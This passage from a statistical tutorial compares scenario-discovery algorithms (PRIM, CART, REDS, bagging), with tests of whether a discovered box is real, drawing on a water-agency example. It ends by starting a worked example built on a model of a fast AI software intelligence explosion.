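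CART's results also depend on its settings. The researchers used different minimum leaf sizes for the two shapes, and for HHCART(D) they plotted coverage and density at every tree depth. Analysts could draw the same plot for CART. In an earlier example by ter Horst, on a tilted four-sided shape, a minimum leaf size of 5% gave 63% coverage and 89% density. Lowering the minimum to 1% raised them to 80% and 92%, but produced more and narrower boxes.

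The number of leaves can also exaggerate how complicated a tree's answer is. With the 5% minimum, the tree had three leaves made up mostly of cases of interest:

| Leaf | Horizontal range | Vertical range | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 to 0.45 | 0.52 to 0.74 | 20% | 98% |
| B | 0.45 to 0.86 | 0.52 to 0.74 | 29% | 93% |
| C | 0.24 to 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.83 | 14% | 68% |

The three leaves form a single box from 0.24 to 0.86 horizontally and 0.52 to 0.83 vertically, with the same 63% coverage and 89% density. CART separated A from B because splitting groups that differ in density lowers the Gini score, even when both groups end up with the same label. An analyst can merge such leaves and then extend the merged box to a neighboring leaf. The leaf directly below this box has the same horizontal range and a density of 45%. Adding it raises coverage to 72% and lowers density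 to roughly 79%.

An analyst can trade coverage against density with CART by changing the leaf size, pruning to several sizes, merging neighbouring leaves or stopping partway down a branch, as in the diabetes table. PRIM still makes the choice easier. Its trajectory can hold dozens of boxes that differ by one thin slice each, and the analyst can use any of them without merging. Pruning a 15-leaf tree one step at a time gives at most 15 trees, often with large jumps between them, and the analyst may have to merge leaves in each one. This is a good reason to start with PRIM, though PRIM won't necessarily find the better region.

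### A rule for choosing

Ott and Hapfelmeier consider it difficult to give a universal rule for choosing between CART and PRIM, because CART tends to perform better on simple problems and PRIM on complex ones, and analysts seldom know beforehand which kind they have. Analysts can still base a working rule on what they do know, which is their inputs, their labels and what their audience needs.

Start with PRIM when there are two labels, the inputs are mostly continuous and the audience wants one or two boxes. The case for it is stronger if the ensemble has few cases of interest, since each peel uses up so little data. Start with CART in any of these situations:

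- The runs have three or more labels, and the analyst wants regions that don't overlap.
- The audience also needs to know where the plan is safe.
- Important inputs have only a few settings, each with a large share of the runs.
- The analyst has to search many outcomes and can't inspect a trajectory for each one.

Running both PRIM and CART makes sense if an expensive or irreversible decision depends on the box. Bryant recommended using algorithms to fill out the frontier between coverage, density and simplicity, and an analyst can plot boxes from both on the same axes. A fair comparison requires merging CART's neighbouring leaves first, then choosing a PRIM box with similar coverage. The analyst can then see which box is denser, how many conditions each has, and whether they restrict the same inputs at similar values.

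PRIM and CART partly agree on the renewable-energy data in the EMA Workbench tutorial. PRIM's three-condition box and the CART leaf both restrict the elasticity of transport demand and the backstop price of biomass. Only PRIM's box also limits the supply of cheap biomass, and it has higher coverage and density than the leaf. The two shared conditions are safer to report. The supply condition appears to help, but it deserves a separate check.

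When CART and PRIM disagree more substantially, the analyst can usually tell from the difference what to try next. If CART finds a dense leaf far from PRIM's box, there may be a second region, and the analyst should rerun PRIM without the runs in its first box. If the tree first splits on a discrete input that PRIM does not restrict, the analyst should rerun PRIM with the original objective function. If PRIM restricts an input that never appears in the tree, the analyst should drop that condition and see how much density falls. For example, if both of the water agency's searches return high growth and low efficiency, but only PRIM adds a narrow limit on the price of imported water, the analyst should doubt the price limit.

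## Testing whether a box is real

A search returns its best box even when the model contains no pattern worth finding. Before the water agency tells its board that the plan fails under high growth and low efficiency, its analysts need evidence that another set of runs from the same model would produce a similar box. They can test the significance of each condition, repeat the search on parts of the data, score the box on new runs, and add inputs they know are irrelevant.

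### Why random data produce dense boxes

A search can find a simple, dense box even when the inputs have no effect on failure. Suppose a random number generator replaces the agency's model and labels 30% of runs as failures, whatever their inputs. The ten inputs form 45 pairs. Splitting one input's range in each pair into five parts and the other's into four gives 900 rectangles, each with about 50 runs in an ensemble of 1,000. A given rectangle has only a 0.24% chance of holding 25 or more failures, but about two of the 900 can be expected to. Each of those would be a box with two conditions and a density of at least 50%, against a base rate of 30%. PRIM and CART can place their limits anywhere and restrict more than two inputs, so they have many more chances to find such a box.

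In a new set of runs, the same rectangle would have a density of about 30%. The original figure was too high because the search picked the rectangle for its unusually large number of failures. Dazard and colleagues call scores calculated on the data used to build a model "severely (optimistically) biased". They also note that critics faulted the original PRIM for having no validation procedure and no measure of a region's significance.

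Chance affects single peels too, especially when slices are small. If a slice holds *k* runs and its true density is *s*, the standard error of PRIM's estimate of that density is:

√(*s*(1 − *s*) / *k*)

If a slice of 20 runs has a true density of 8%, the standard error of its estimated density is 6 percentage points, so PRIM can easily treat an ordinary slice as empty.

*Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2019) gives an example with five inputs, each between 0 and 1. A run is a case of interest if the first input is above 0.6 and the second above 0.8, except that 0.2% of the labels are wrong. A sample of 100 runs contained nine true cases. PRIM also restricted the third and fourth inputs, which had no effect, because the nine cases left gaps at the edges of those inputs' ranges. The search also had to stop when 20 runs were left in the box, so at least 11 runs in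 the final box lay outside the true region.

### Quasi-p-values

Bryant and Lempert's 2010 paper includes a test of whether chance could explain the gain in density from a single condition. The analyst removes that condition, keeps the others, and calculates the density *d* of the larger box. If the original box has *n* runs and *h* cases of interest, the *quasi-p-value* is the probability of getting *h* or more cases in *n* independent draws, each with a chance *d* of being a case of interest:

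quasi-p = Σ (from *k* = *h* to *n*) C(*n*, *k*) × *d*^*k* × (1 − *d*)^(*n* − *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose the agency's box holds 40 runs, 36 of them failures, and removing the limit on the price of imported water lowers density from 90% to 80%. If each draw has an 80% chance of being a failure, the chance of 36 or more failures in 40 draws is about 7.6%, so the price limit fails the test at the usual 5% level. With 38 failures, the chance would be 0.8%, and the limit would pass.

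The value is only "quasi" because an ordinary p-value assumes that the analyst chose the condition before seeing the data, whereas PRIM chose it for how well it fit the data. False findings accumulate quickly when several conditions are tested. *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine* simulated clinical trials with three patient characteristics that had no effect. When each was tested at the 5% level, at least one appeared significant in about 14% of trials. With nine independent characteristics, the figure would be 37%. Bryant warns in the sdtoolkit documentation that the test's assumptions are "likely not actually met".

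The test can also be too strict. The EMA Workbench tutorial dropped a limit on biofuel production cost from its renewable-energy box, and that limit had a quasi-p-value of 0.157. The box contains 95 runs without the limit and 87 with it, but the formula treats those 87 as new draws even though they are all among the 95. As a result, no limit that removed only eight runs could have passed. Even if all eight had been affordable, the quasi-p-value would have been about 0.10.

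A more direct calculation uses the eight excluded runs, only one of which was too expensive, compared with 68 of all 95. Eight runs drawn at random from the 95 would include at most one that was too expensive about 0.05% of the time. But PRIM had 18 slices to choose from at each peel. Multiplying by 18 to account for this gives about 1%, and multiplying by all 378 slices that PRIM compared on the way to this box gives about 20%. Because the right multiplier is uncertain, a quasi-p-value works best as a rough filter, where a very small value is reassuring and a middling one calls for another check.

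### Repeating the search on subsets

In a resampling test, the analyst draws a random subset of the runs, repeats the whole search, finds a box with about the same coverage or density as the original, and notes which inputs it restricts. After many repeats, the analyst counts how often each input returned. The tutorial did this ten times for the four-condition box, with the same counts whether it matched boxes on coverage or on density:

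| Input | Searches in which it returned | Quasi-p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of transport demand | 10 of 10 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Backstop price of biomass | 10 of 10 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Supply of low-cost biomass | 10 of 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Biofuel production cost | 9 of 10 | 0.157 |
| Biofuel yield | 2 of 10 | Not in the box |
| Electricity co-product | 2 of 10 | Not in the box |
| The other three inputs | 0 of 10 | Not in the box |

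The two tests agree on the three main conditions and disagree on production cost. The cost limit's 90% return rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because every subset comes from the same 882 runs. A random half of the data would contain about four of the eight runs that the cost limit excluded, and nearly all of those four would be affordable. PRIM would therefore tend to make the same cut, even if those runs were affordable only by chance. Resampling can't detect a chance pattern spread across the whole ensemble, though it is good at detecting conditions that depend on a handful of runs.

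Cheap biofuel production plausibly makes the policy less expensive, so the condition may well be real. The better reason to drop it is that it adds little to the box.

Ten repeats are also too few. An input that returns in nine of them could have a true return rate from about 56% to nearly 100%, and one that returns in two could have a rate from 3% to 56%. Running a hundred repeats takes little extra effort because the analyst reruns only the search, not the model. The analyst should also record each input's limits in every repeat. The tutorial's output shows how often production cost returned but not whether its limit stayed near $73.

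### Fresh runs

The most convincing check is to run the model again with new input combinations, leave the box unchanged, and recalculate its coverage and density. The search did not use these runs, so the new scores are not biased in the box's favour. If a box's density was 85% in the search and is 83% on the new runs, the difference is probably noise, but a drop to 60% means that much of the original density was luck.

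In Arzamasov's experiments, boxes found in larger ensembles had a higher average density on fresh runs. The experiments covered 32 mathematical functions and a model of an electricity grid. For each one, Arzamasov applied PRIM to 50 separate ensembles of 400, 800 and 1,600 runs, then scored the last box on each trajectory on 10,000 fresh runs. The average density on those runs was 81% for boxes found with 400 runs, 87% with 800 and 91% with 1,600.

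Measuring a box's density precisely can take many runs. If the true density is 80%, 256 fresh runs inside the box give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the box holds 5% of the input space, getting those 256 runs takes about 5,100 runs across the full ranges. The analyst can avoid the extra runs by sampling only inside the box, since density doesn't depend on runs elsewhere. Measuring coverage still requires a sample of the whole space, because coverage also depends on how many cases of interest fall outside the box.

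If the model is too slow to run again, the analyst can set aside some of the existing runs before the search. This works poorly when cases of interest are rare. Setting aside a third of the renewable-energy ensemble would leave about 30 of the 89 high-cost cases for testing, and a coverage of 75% would have a standard error of about eight percentage points. Cross-validation, which analysts also use to prune CART trees, makes better use of the data. But Dazard and colleagues warn that the analyst has to repeat every step of model building in each fold, and that the estimates still vary a lot in small samples.

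One of those steps is the analyst's choice of a box from the trajectory. Ott and Hapfelmeier caution that too much user involvement may increase the risk of overfitting (fitting a box to accidents of the sample). For cross-validation, the analyst can replace the manual choice with a fixed rule, such as "take the largest box with a density of at least 80%". Overfitting also arises if the analyst sees a disappointing score on fresh runs, adjusts the box and scores it on those runs again. The adjusted box needs a new set of runs because the analyst has already used the first set to change it.

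Beating the base rate on fresh runs isn't enough to show that a box is real. In one test on the grid model, Arzamasov flipped half the labels at random, so they contained no information. Boxes found in these data still reached densities of 57% to 64% on the test runs, against a base rate of 54%, because the region of interest lay towards the middle of the input space and trimming any edge helped a little. The analyst should also compare the density on fresh runs with the density found in the search, since the audience will hear the search figure.

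### Planted noise inputs

An analyst can add columns of random numbers to the table of runs and repeat the search, without running the model again. The model never used these numbers, so any condition the search places on them is spurious. If the real inputs include categories or integers, shuffled copies of those inputs work better than random numbers, because PRIM treats large and small slices of the data differently and the copies produce slices similar in size to the originals.

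Suppose the agency has 12 real inputs and plants ten more, giving them new random values for each of 50 searches. On average, PRIM restricts a planted input in 20% of the searches. If eight of the real inputs also have no effect, the agency should expect about 1.6 false conditions among them per box. A limit on the price of imported water that appears in 25% of searches would be hard to distinguish from noise, while a limit on growth that appears in every search would stand out. Planted inputs may slightly change which real conditions PRIM finds, because they give it more slices to choose from. The agency should therefore use them to judge the original box and not report a box from the enlarged table.

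Ter Horst and colleagues include this kind of check in their workflow for comparing algorithms, adding enough random inputs to bring a dataset up to 30 dimensions. Arzamasov's experiments with PRIM included 19 functions in which some inputs had no effect. When PRIM restricted more inputs than mattered, it restricted an average of 2.78 too many with 400 runs, 2.35 with 800 and 2.18 with 1,600. Pasting made almost no difference. The true number of irrelevant inputs restricted could be higher, because a box that misses one relevant input and restricts one irrelevant input still has the right total.

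These figures describe the last box on the trajectory, where false conditions are most likely, so an analyst who stops earlier should do better. Quadrupling the ensemble removed less than a quarter of the excess. Training a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, was far more effective. Arzamasov used it to label 100,000 new points and ran PRIM on those, which cut the excess to about 0.1 at every ensemble size. The labels are the forest's predictions, not simulation results, so these points can't replace fresh runs as a test.

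### How different failures appear

When two inputs are correlated, PRIM may restrict one in some resamples and the other in the rest. Suppose the agency samples population growth and housing construction so that they rise together, and PRIM restricts population growth in 55 of 100 resamples and construction in the other 45. An analyst who keeps only conditions that appear in more than 90% of resamples would discard both, although one or the other appears every time. To fix this, the analyst can count how often at least one of them appears, then make new runs in which the two inputs vary independently. Latin hypercube sampling normally combines values at random, so this problem arises mainly when the analyst has linked inputs on purpose or has very few runs.

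An input can also appear in the box in every resample while its limit varies. If the limit on efficiency stays between 0.38 and 0.42 in most resamples but the limit on growth ranges from 0.35 to 0.60, the agency should report the growth limit as a range. Arzamasov measured this instability by taking pairs of boxes from separate ensembles and dividing the volume they share by the total volume they cover. PRIM averaged 42.6% with 400 runs and 47.2% with 1,600. Small shifts in individual limits can produce scores this low. If two boxes of equal size overlap by 90% on each of five inputs, they share only 59% of each box's volume, which gives a score of 42%. Arzamasov (2020), in *Comprehensible and Robust Knowledge Discovery from Small Datasets*, goes further and describes PRIM's results on small datasets as "essentially random subgroups".

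A large fall in density on fresh runs usually means the box is too small or has too many conditions. CART leaves need the same scrutiny. In the climate-pathway data, Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen found a leaf in which 15 of 16 runs belonged to one pathway, a density of 94%. With so few runs, the true density could be as low as 70%, and perhaps lower, since this was one of the purest of 15 leaves.

Fuzzy boundaries instead produce a modest density in the search that stays about the same on fresh runs. Ter Horst and colleagues attribute fuzzy boundaries to random elements in the model, strongly non-linear relationships, and tipping points where a small change in an input has a large effect. If the agency's model includes random weather, for example, the plan may fail in only 70% of runs with identical inputs. If that is true throughout a region, no box inside it can have a true density above 70%,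 and any higher measured density is due to chance.

To find out whether randomness is the cause, the analyst can pick a few input combinations near the edge of the box and run each 50 times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the model's random draws. If the same point produces both successes and failures, the boundary really is blurred. If each point always gives the same result, the shape of the region is a more likely cause, and a different method, such as several boxes or a combined result from many PRIM searches, may fit it better. Fresh runs of a random model also need new seeds, because if every run uses the same simulated weather, the box may describe only that particular sequence of wet and dry years.

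### The model and the world

The checks described here all test how well the agency's box describes the model. They don't test whether the real plan would fail under high growth and low efficiency, which is what the board will naturally take the box to mean.

Suppose the model assumes that households never use less water when prices rise, but real households do. The box could reappear in every resample, keep its density on 10,000 fresh runs and contain no planted inputs, yet its growth limit would still be too low. Fresh runs come from the same equations, so adding more of them only estimates the wrong limit more precisely. The agency would need evidence from outside the ensemble. For example, it could check how demand responded to past price rises or repeat the search on another team's model that makes different assumptions about households.

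## What to do when a single box fits badly

A box can perform about as well on new runs and still describe the failures poorly, with modest coverage and density at every point on the trajectory. The fix depends on the cause. The quickest way to find the cause is to plot the runs on the inputs that the search restricts most often, marking the failures outside the box and the successes inside it. Errors along one sloping edge need a different fix from a separate cluster of missed failures.

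### A slanted or curved boundary

Suppose the water agency's plan fails whenever demand growth exceeds efficiency by more than 0.3, with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The failures fill a triangle that holds 24.5% of the runs. The largest box that fits inside the triangle, with growth above 0.65 and efficiency below 0.35, covers exactly half of the failures. Any larger box would also include successes. A single condition on the difference between the two inputs would capture all the failures and no successes.

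*Improving scenario discovery using orthogonal rotations* (Dalal, Han and colleagues, 2013) proposed PCA-PRIM, a method that finds such combinations automatically by rotating the inputs before PRIM starts peeling. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a cloud of points is most and least spread out. The analyst puts the inputs on a common scale, finds these directions for the cases of interest, and restates every run in the new coordinates. In the example, the new axes are growth plus efficiency and growth minus efficiency, and PRIM has to trim only the difference.

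PCA sets the new axes by the spread of the cases of interest, which doesn't always line up with the boundary. It does here because the triangle is symmetrical. If efficiency counted twice as much as growth, the axes would be about 10 degrees off, and PRIM would again have to cut off corners of the region.

On simulated test data, PCA-PRIM improved on PRIM by an average of 37% across several quality measures. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), whose paper *REDS* proposes a different improvement to PRIM, include this work among studies that did not evaluate their methods on independent data. Some of the gain may therefore be overfitting, since a rotation gives PRIM more freedom to fit chance patterns in the sample.

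Rotation can also make a box very hard to read. With nine inputs, each new axis may be a weighted sum of all nine. Dalal and colleagues therefore tested a constrained version, CPCA-PRIM, which combines inputs only within groups that the user specifies, such as technology costs. Its average gain on the test data was only 14%, but on a renewable-energy policy model both versions gained about 16%. The constrained version is the better default because Parker and colleagues found that users liked rotated inputs mainly when the combined inputs were conceptually similar.

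Ter Horst and colleagues point out two further limits of PCA-PRIM. It applies one rotation to the whole input space, so it can't follow a boundary whose slope varies across that space. It also handles categorical inputs poorly, because they have no natural position on an axis. Oblique trees such as HHCART(D) can angle each cut separately, but this gave them no advantage in the tests described earlier.

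An analyst who understands the model can often do better by combining inputs by hand. Suppose population ranges from 1 to 2 million, daily use per person ranges from 100 to 200 litres, and the plan fails when total demand exceeds 250 million litres a day. The boundary between success and failure is a curve, so a box on the two inputs that contains no successes can cover at most 54% of the failures. If the analyst adds a column for total demand, which is population times use per person, the single condition that it exceeds 250 million litres a day covers all the failures. The board also already knows what total demand means. Ratios such as reservoir capacity per resident work the same way.

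Arzamasov cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that the trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility is a myth, which persists because practitioners make little effort to find useful features. Arzamasov thinks this may be partly true. The total-demand column, for example, makes the description both shorter and more accurate. But a new column can come too close to the label. "The plan fails when supply divided by demand is below 1" may only repeat the definition of a shortage. A useful combination is one that people could estimate or monitor without running the model.

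### Several separate regions

When the missed failures form their own cluster, the simplest remedy is covering, which repeats the search. Ter Horst and colleagues report that Guivarch and co-authors showed in 2016 that repeated searches essentially break complex or unconnected shapes into simpler parts. For example, an L-shaped region becomes two boxes.

Covering works less well if the first box stretches across two regions and the gap between them. A plot of the runs inside the box shows this, because the failures gather at both ends. The analyst can split the ensemble at the gap and search each side separately, or merge neighbouring leaves of a CART tree and keep the few densest groups.

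Each extra box makes the result harder to explain and usually adds less coverage than the one before. Suppose there are 1,000 failures, and three successive boxes cover 550, 250 and 50 of them. The third box raises coverage by only five percentage points and adds another set of conditions. The agency could report two boxes and say that they leave 20% of the failures unexplained.

A recent theorem helps explain why one box so often falls short. In *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked which group of cases differs most from the whole population, among groups of at least a given size. They assumed a *partition model*, in which the input space divides into a finite number of regions and the outcome's probability distribution is constant within each region. They proved that for any minimum size, some best group consists of whole regions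 plus at most part of one more. If every region has a different distribution, all best groups have this form.

Their measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For runs with two labels, it depends only on the group's density *d* and the base rate *b*:

KL = *d* × ln(*d* / *b*) + (1 − *d*) × ln((1 − *d*) / (1 − *b*))

The divergence is zero when density equals the base rate and grows as density moves away from it in either direction. Because the divergence is a convex function of density, a best group never needs parts of two regions. If a group contains half of one region and half of another, the analyst can swap runs from one for runs from the other while keeping the group the same size. Swapping in at least one direction never lowers the divergence, so the analyst can continue that way until one region is entirely in or out of the group.

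Suppose the agency's ensemble has three regions. Region A holds 10% of the runs, of which 90% fail. Region B, in a distant part of the input space, also holds 10%, of which 80% fail. Region C holds the remaining 80%, of which 5% fail. The base rate is 21%, and the best groups are:

| Minimum share of runs | Best group | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | 90% |
| 15% | A and half of B | 87% |
| 20% | A and B | 85% |
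| 30% | A, B and an eighth of C | 58% |
| 80% | C | 5% |

A single box that starts at A can't reach B without crossing C. If it has to hold 15% of the runs, it takes the other 5% from C, and its density is 62% instead of 87%. A single box can match the best group only if the regions in that group form a box. Yang and colleagues conclude that methods restricted to one set of joint conditions will in general miss the optimum.

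The theorem is about divergence, which scenario discovery doesn't usually try to maximise. In the last row of the table, the best group by this measure is the safe region, because an unusually low failure rate also counts as a difference. The theorem also doesn't account for coverage. With a minimum of 5% of the runs, half of A scores as well as all of A because both have a density of 90%, even though half of A covers 21% of the failures and all of A covers 43%. The theorem doesn't penalise extra conditions either, so an agency can't use it to decide whether a second box is worth explaining.

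Yang and colleagues tested a practical procedure in which a tree divides the space into nearly uniform leaves and a greedy algorithm then chooses which leaves to combine. The algorithm is greedy because choosing the best set of whole regions is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every case. Across 19 benchmark datasets, the procedure had the best average rank over a wide range of minimum sizes. Those tests used continuous outcomes rather than runs labelled as successes or failures. An analyst with two labels who wants only dense groups can simply rank the leaves by density and add them in that order.

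### A box that changes with the sample

If PRIM restricts different inputs each time the analyst resamples the runs, the first thing to try is a different peel fraction, which requires no new algorithm. Arzamasov and Böhm compared PRIM at a fixed fraction of 0.05 with a version that used cross-validation to choose among seven fractions from 0.03 to 0.2. They used the 32 functions and the grid model from Arzamasov's experiments, with 400 runs per ensemble. On average, cross-validation raised the final box's density on new data from 81% to 86%. It also cut the number of restricted inputs from 7.8 to 4.3, which makes the box easier to explain, and the number of irrelevant ones among them from 2.8 to 0.3.

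Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, went further. To keep PRIM from getting stuck on a box that is only locally the best, they borrowed an idea from random forests and varied both the data and the inputs. Their version repeats four steps, for example 50 times:

1. Draw a random sample of the runs with replacement, as large as the original ensemble.
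2. Choose a random subset of the inputs.
3. Run PRIM on that sample, using only those inputs.
4. Add the resulting boxes to a common pool.

At the end, the method discards every box that another box beats on coverage and density. A search that leaves out the strongest input has to use the others, which can lead to boxes that ordinary PRIM would never reach. The analyst can also use the repeated searches to score how much each input matters. Kwakkel and Cunningham call the method "bagging", but Arzamasov notes that "bumping" is the correct term, because bagging averages several models and this method selects from them.

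The evidence for bagging is mixed. Kwakkel and Cunningham reanalysed three published cases and found the bagged version more robust to new data, less prone to overfitting and better at handling inputs of different types. Arzamasov and Böhm found smaller benefits on the 33 functions. With 400 runs and both methods tuned, bagging raised average density from 85.9% to 86.6% and produced simpler boxes, which restricted 3.5 inputs on average instead of 4.3. But the boxes were no more stable, since those from separate ensembles overlapped by 45% of their joint volume, compared with 47% without bagging. Bagging is most worth trying when the inputs are of mixed types, which those 33-function figures did not cover.

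Each box from the pool is as easy to read as any other PRIM box, but the set is harder to use because its boxes come from separate searches and aren't nested. Moving one step along the trade-off curve may replace two conditions with two entirely different ones.

### Too few runs

Some models take hours or days per run, so the analyst can't simply enlarge the ensemble. Arzamasov and Böhm developed REDS (Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios) for this situation. This method, mentioned earlier, trains a random forest on the existing runs, uses it to label 100,000 new points, and applies PRIM to them. Other statistical models, such as boosted trees, can replace the forest.

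No new information about the simulation enters at any point, so it may seem odd that this helps. The gain comes from using the existing runs more efficiently. PRIM judges a slice only by the runs inside it, while a random forest also uses what it has learned from runs outside. REDS should choose better peels when, for most slices, its average squared error is smaller than PRIM's, which is the square of the standard error given earlier for a slice of *k* runs with a true density of *s*:

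average squared error of the model's density estimate < *s*(1 − *s*) / *k*

For the earlier slice of 20 runs with a true density of 8%, PRIM's typical error is 6 percentage points. Arzamasov reduced this error to 1.4 percentage points by using 100,000 points labelled by a forest trained on all 400 runs.

Smaller errors can't fully explain why the forest's labels help PRIM. On a test function with 20 inputs, the forest's estimates were less accurate than PRIM's for all 40 slices at the first peel. Only three slices were clearly right to remove. PRIM chose a slice other than these three in 26% of trials when it used the original runs, but in only 0.3% when it used the forest's labels. PRIM chooses a slice based only on how the slices rank, and the forest's errors hardly changed the ranking.

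The table shows averages over the 33 functions, with boosted trees as the intermediate model in REDS. Density is the final box's density on 20,000 separate test points, and overlap is again a share of joint volume.

| Method | Runs | Density | Overlap | Restricted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM, tuned peel fraction | 400 | 85.9% | 47.3% | 4.3 |
| PRIM, tuned peel fraction | 800 | 90.5% | 49.0% | 4.4 |
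| REDS | 200 | 86.4% | 51.3% | 3.0 |
| REDS | 400 | 92.6% | 53.6% | 3.6 |

Arzamasov and Böhm found that REDS needed 50–75% fewer runs than tuned PRIM, depending on the measure. It reached a similar density with half as many runs, and on overlap it did better with 200 runs than PRIM did with 800. The advantage was larger for functions with more inputs. Summaries of REDS often give an average reduction of 75%, but that figure comes from Arzamasov's first version of the study, which compared REDS with PRIM at a fixed peel fraction and found that REDS with 400 runs did about as well as PRIM with 1,600.

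REDS also did well on the 882 renewable-energy runs, for which the researchers had no simulation model to produce more data. In repeated cross-validation with a random forest as the intermediate model, average density rose from 84% to 94%, and the number of restricted inputs fell from 4.9 to 3.8. The scores used real simulation results, so they are good evidence that the improvement was not an artifact of the forest's own predictions.

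The intermediate model can still mislead. Adding new points removes random noise from the search but doesn't correct the model's mistakes. If the original ensemble has only four failures in a small second region, the forest may smooth them away, and then none of the 100,000 new points will reveal the region. True-or-false labels also hide uncertainty. A forest that gives every point in an area a 30% chance of failure will label them all as successes. The analyst can avoid this by giving PRIM the predicted probabilities instead. Arzamasov and Böhm also caution that how well REDS works may depend on the complexity of the boundary, which they had tested only through the number of inputs.

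The new points can't replace fresh runs as a test of the box. Significance tests on them are also meaningless, because counting 100,000 predictions as 100,000 independent simulation runs lets nearly every condition pass. The agency should therefore report the final box's scores on simulation runs that it did not use to train the forest.

A box from REDS is no harder to read than one from PRIM, but the agency has to explain an extra model to anyone who asks how the box was found. REDS is also slower, though every search in the benchmark took less than 800 seconds. That time is trivial when the simulation runs overnight, but it is a drawback in a live workshop, where ter Horst and colleagues say an algorithm should return results within seconds or perhaps tens of seconds.

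### A trade-off fixed too early

Some algorithms combine coverage and density in one score and return a single box. Arzamasov and Böhm use a model with one input to show that the choice of box can depend on the range sampled, even when the failures stay the same. Every run fails when the input is below 1, half fail on average between 1 and 2, and none fail above 2. A common score, weighted relative accuracy, multiplies a box's mass by the difference between its density and the base rate. If the analyst samples the input from 0 to 2.5, the box from 0 to 1 scores 0.16 and the box from 0 to 2 scores 0.12. If the range extends to 4, the box from 0 to 2 scores higher, at 0.19 against 0.16. PRIM's trajectory would include both boxes, and the analyst could choose between them.

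PRIM has a milder version of the same problem. Kwakkel's many-objective search avoids it by optimising coverage, density and simplicity together. The search begins with boxes that each restrict only a few inputs, and a box qualifies only if its conditions pass the quasi-p-value test, which limits overfitting. It returns ordinary boxes, so the results are no harder to interpret.

As reported earlier, many-objective search brought slight gains and took a long time to compute, so the faster approach in that comparison will usually do. In that approach, Kwakkel ran PRIM separately on combinations of one, two, three or more significant inputs, removed boxes with conditions that failed the quasi-p-value test, and pooled the best of the rest. This is practical with nine inputs, which have only 129 combinations of up to three, but 46 inputs have 16,261, so the analyst would need to narrow the list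 first. Many-objective search makes more sense if the agency wants to add a further goal, such as stability across samples, which Kwakkel suggests as an extension.

### When no short rule fits

Analysts can also replace boxes with logistic regression or gradient boosted trees, which estimate a probability of failure for every combination of inputs. Reed Group's training materials, *Intro to Scenario Discovery*, cover both methods alongside PRIM and CART.

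Logistic regression gives each input a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability *p*. For a plan that tends to fail when growth exceeds efficiency by more than 0.3, a fitted model might be:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3 + 10 × growth − 10 × efficiency

With growth at 0.7 and efficiency at 0.2, the right-hand side is 2, which gives a failure probability of 88%. Raising growth by 0.1 multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.7. The line where *p* is 50% is straight but can slope in any direction. To fit a curved boundary, the analyst has to add squares or products of inputs.

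Boosted trees can fit curved boundaries without such help. The algorithm builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions. The sum can approximate almost any boundary in small steps, but it does not give the analyst a readable rule. Arzamasov groups boosted trees with neural networks as models with a complex internal structure.

With either method, the analyst can trade coverage against density by changing the probability at which a run counts as a predicted failure. A contour map of two inputs can show the board where failure becomes likely, but with nine inputs each map has to hold seven fixed, and a board can't easily turn nine weights into warning signs. The probabilities, like density, depend on how the analyst sampled the inputs. Ter Horst and colleagues note that several research groups have tried logistic regression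 because it may be closer to how people think about cause and effect, but that its benefits and drawbacks compared with PRIM are still unclear.

Even an agency that wants a box can compare it with boosted trees. Suppose its best box has 75% coverage and 75% density on fresh runs. If boosted trees reach 90% on both, the inputs contain information that the box can't capture, and a rotation or a second box may recover some of it. If boosted trees also reach only about 75%, the cause is more likely to be randomness in the model or too few runs, and reshaping the box probably won't help.

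### Which of these changes analysts use

Most published studies still use standard PRIM. Ter Horst and colleagues found that few of the proposed improvements had been widely adopted. The main exception is the lenient objective function, which spread because the most widely used software package made it the default. Low adoption is therefore weak evidence that the other methods don't work. But the evidence for them is often weak too, because researchers tended to test each one on a few cases they chose themselves. REDS has the broadest benchmark of the methods described here, but its inventors ran the tests.

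An agency that uses one of these methods should show the result beside the ordinary PRIM box and score both on the same new simulation runs. If a rotated box raises density only from 78% to 81%, the board may reasonably prefer the ordinary box, which is easier to interpret. The extra conditions of a second box are much easier to justify if they raise coverage from 50% to 85%.

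## Worked example on a model of fast AI takeoff

A small model of AI progress is a useful test for scenario discovery because its outcome follows from a short formula, so an analyst can draw the true region first and then see how well different boxes describe it. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens after AI takes over all the research work at an AI company. AI research produces better AI software, which then does more research. Forethought's earlier paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argued that this loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much progress would follow, and how quickly.

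The simulation holds computing power fixed, so all progress comes from software, which here includes algorithms, training data and techniques for using a finished model. It begins when a company deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast.

### The four inputs

| Input | Low | Median | High | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (*f*) | 2 | 8 | 32 | Logarithmic |
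| Returns to software R&D (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Logarithmic |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Linear |
| Diminishing returns to parallel labour (*p*) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Logarithmic |

The initial speed-up is the pace of software progress just after full automation divided by the pace from 2020 to 2024. Davidson and Houlden estimated it in several ways. Surveys of researchers suggested 10, 21 or 28, depending on the question. A simple economic model gave 15, because 30 times as many researchers would multiply the pace by 2.8 and thinking 30 times as fast would multiply it by 5.5. They chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

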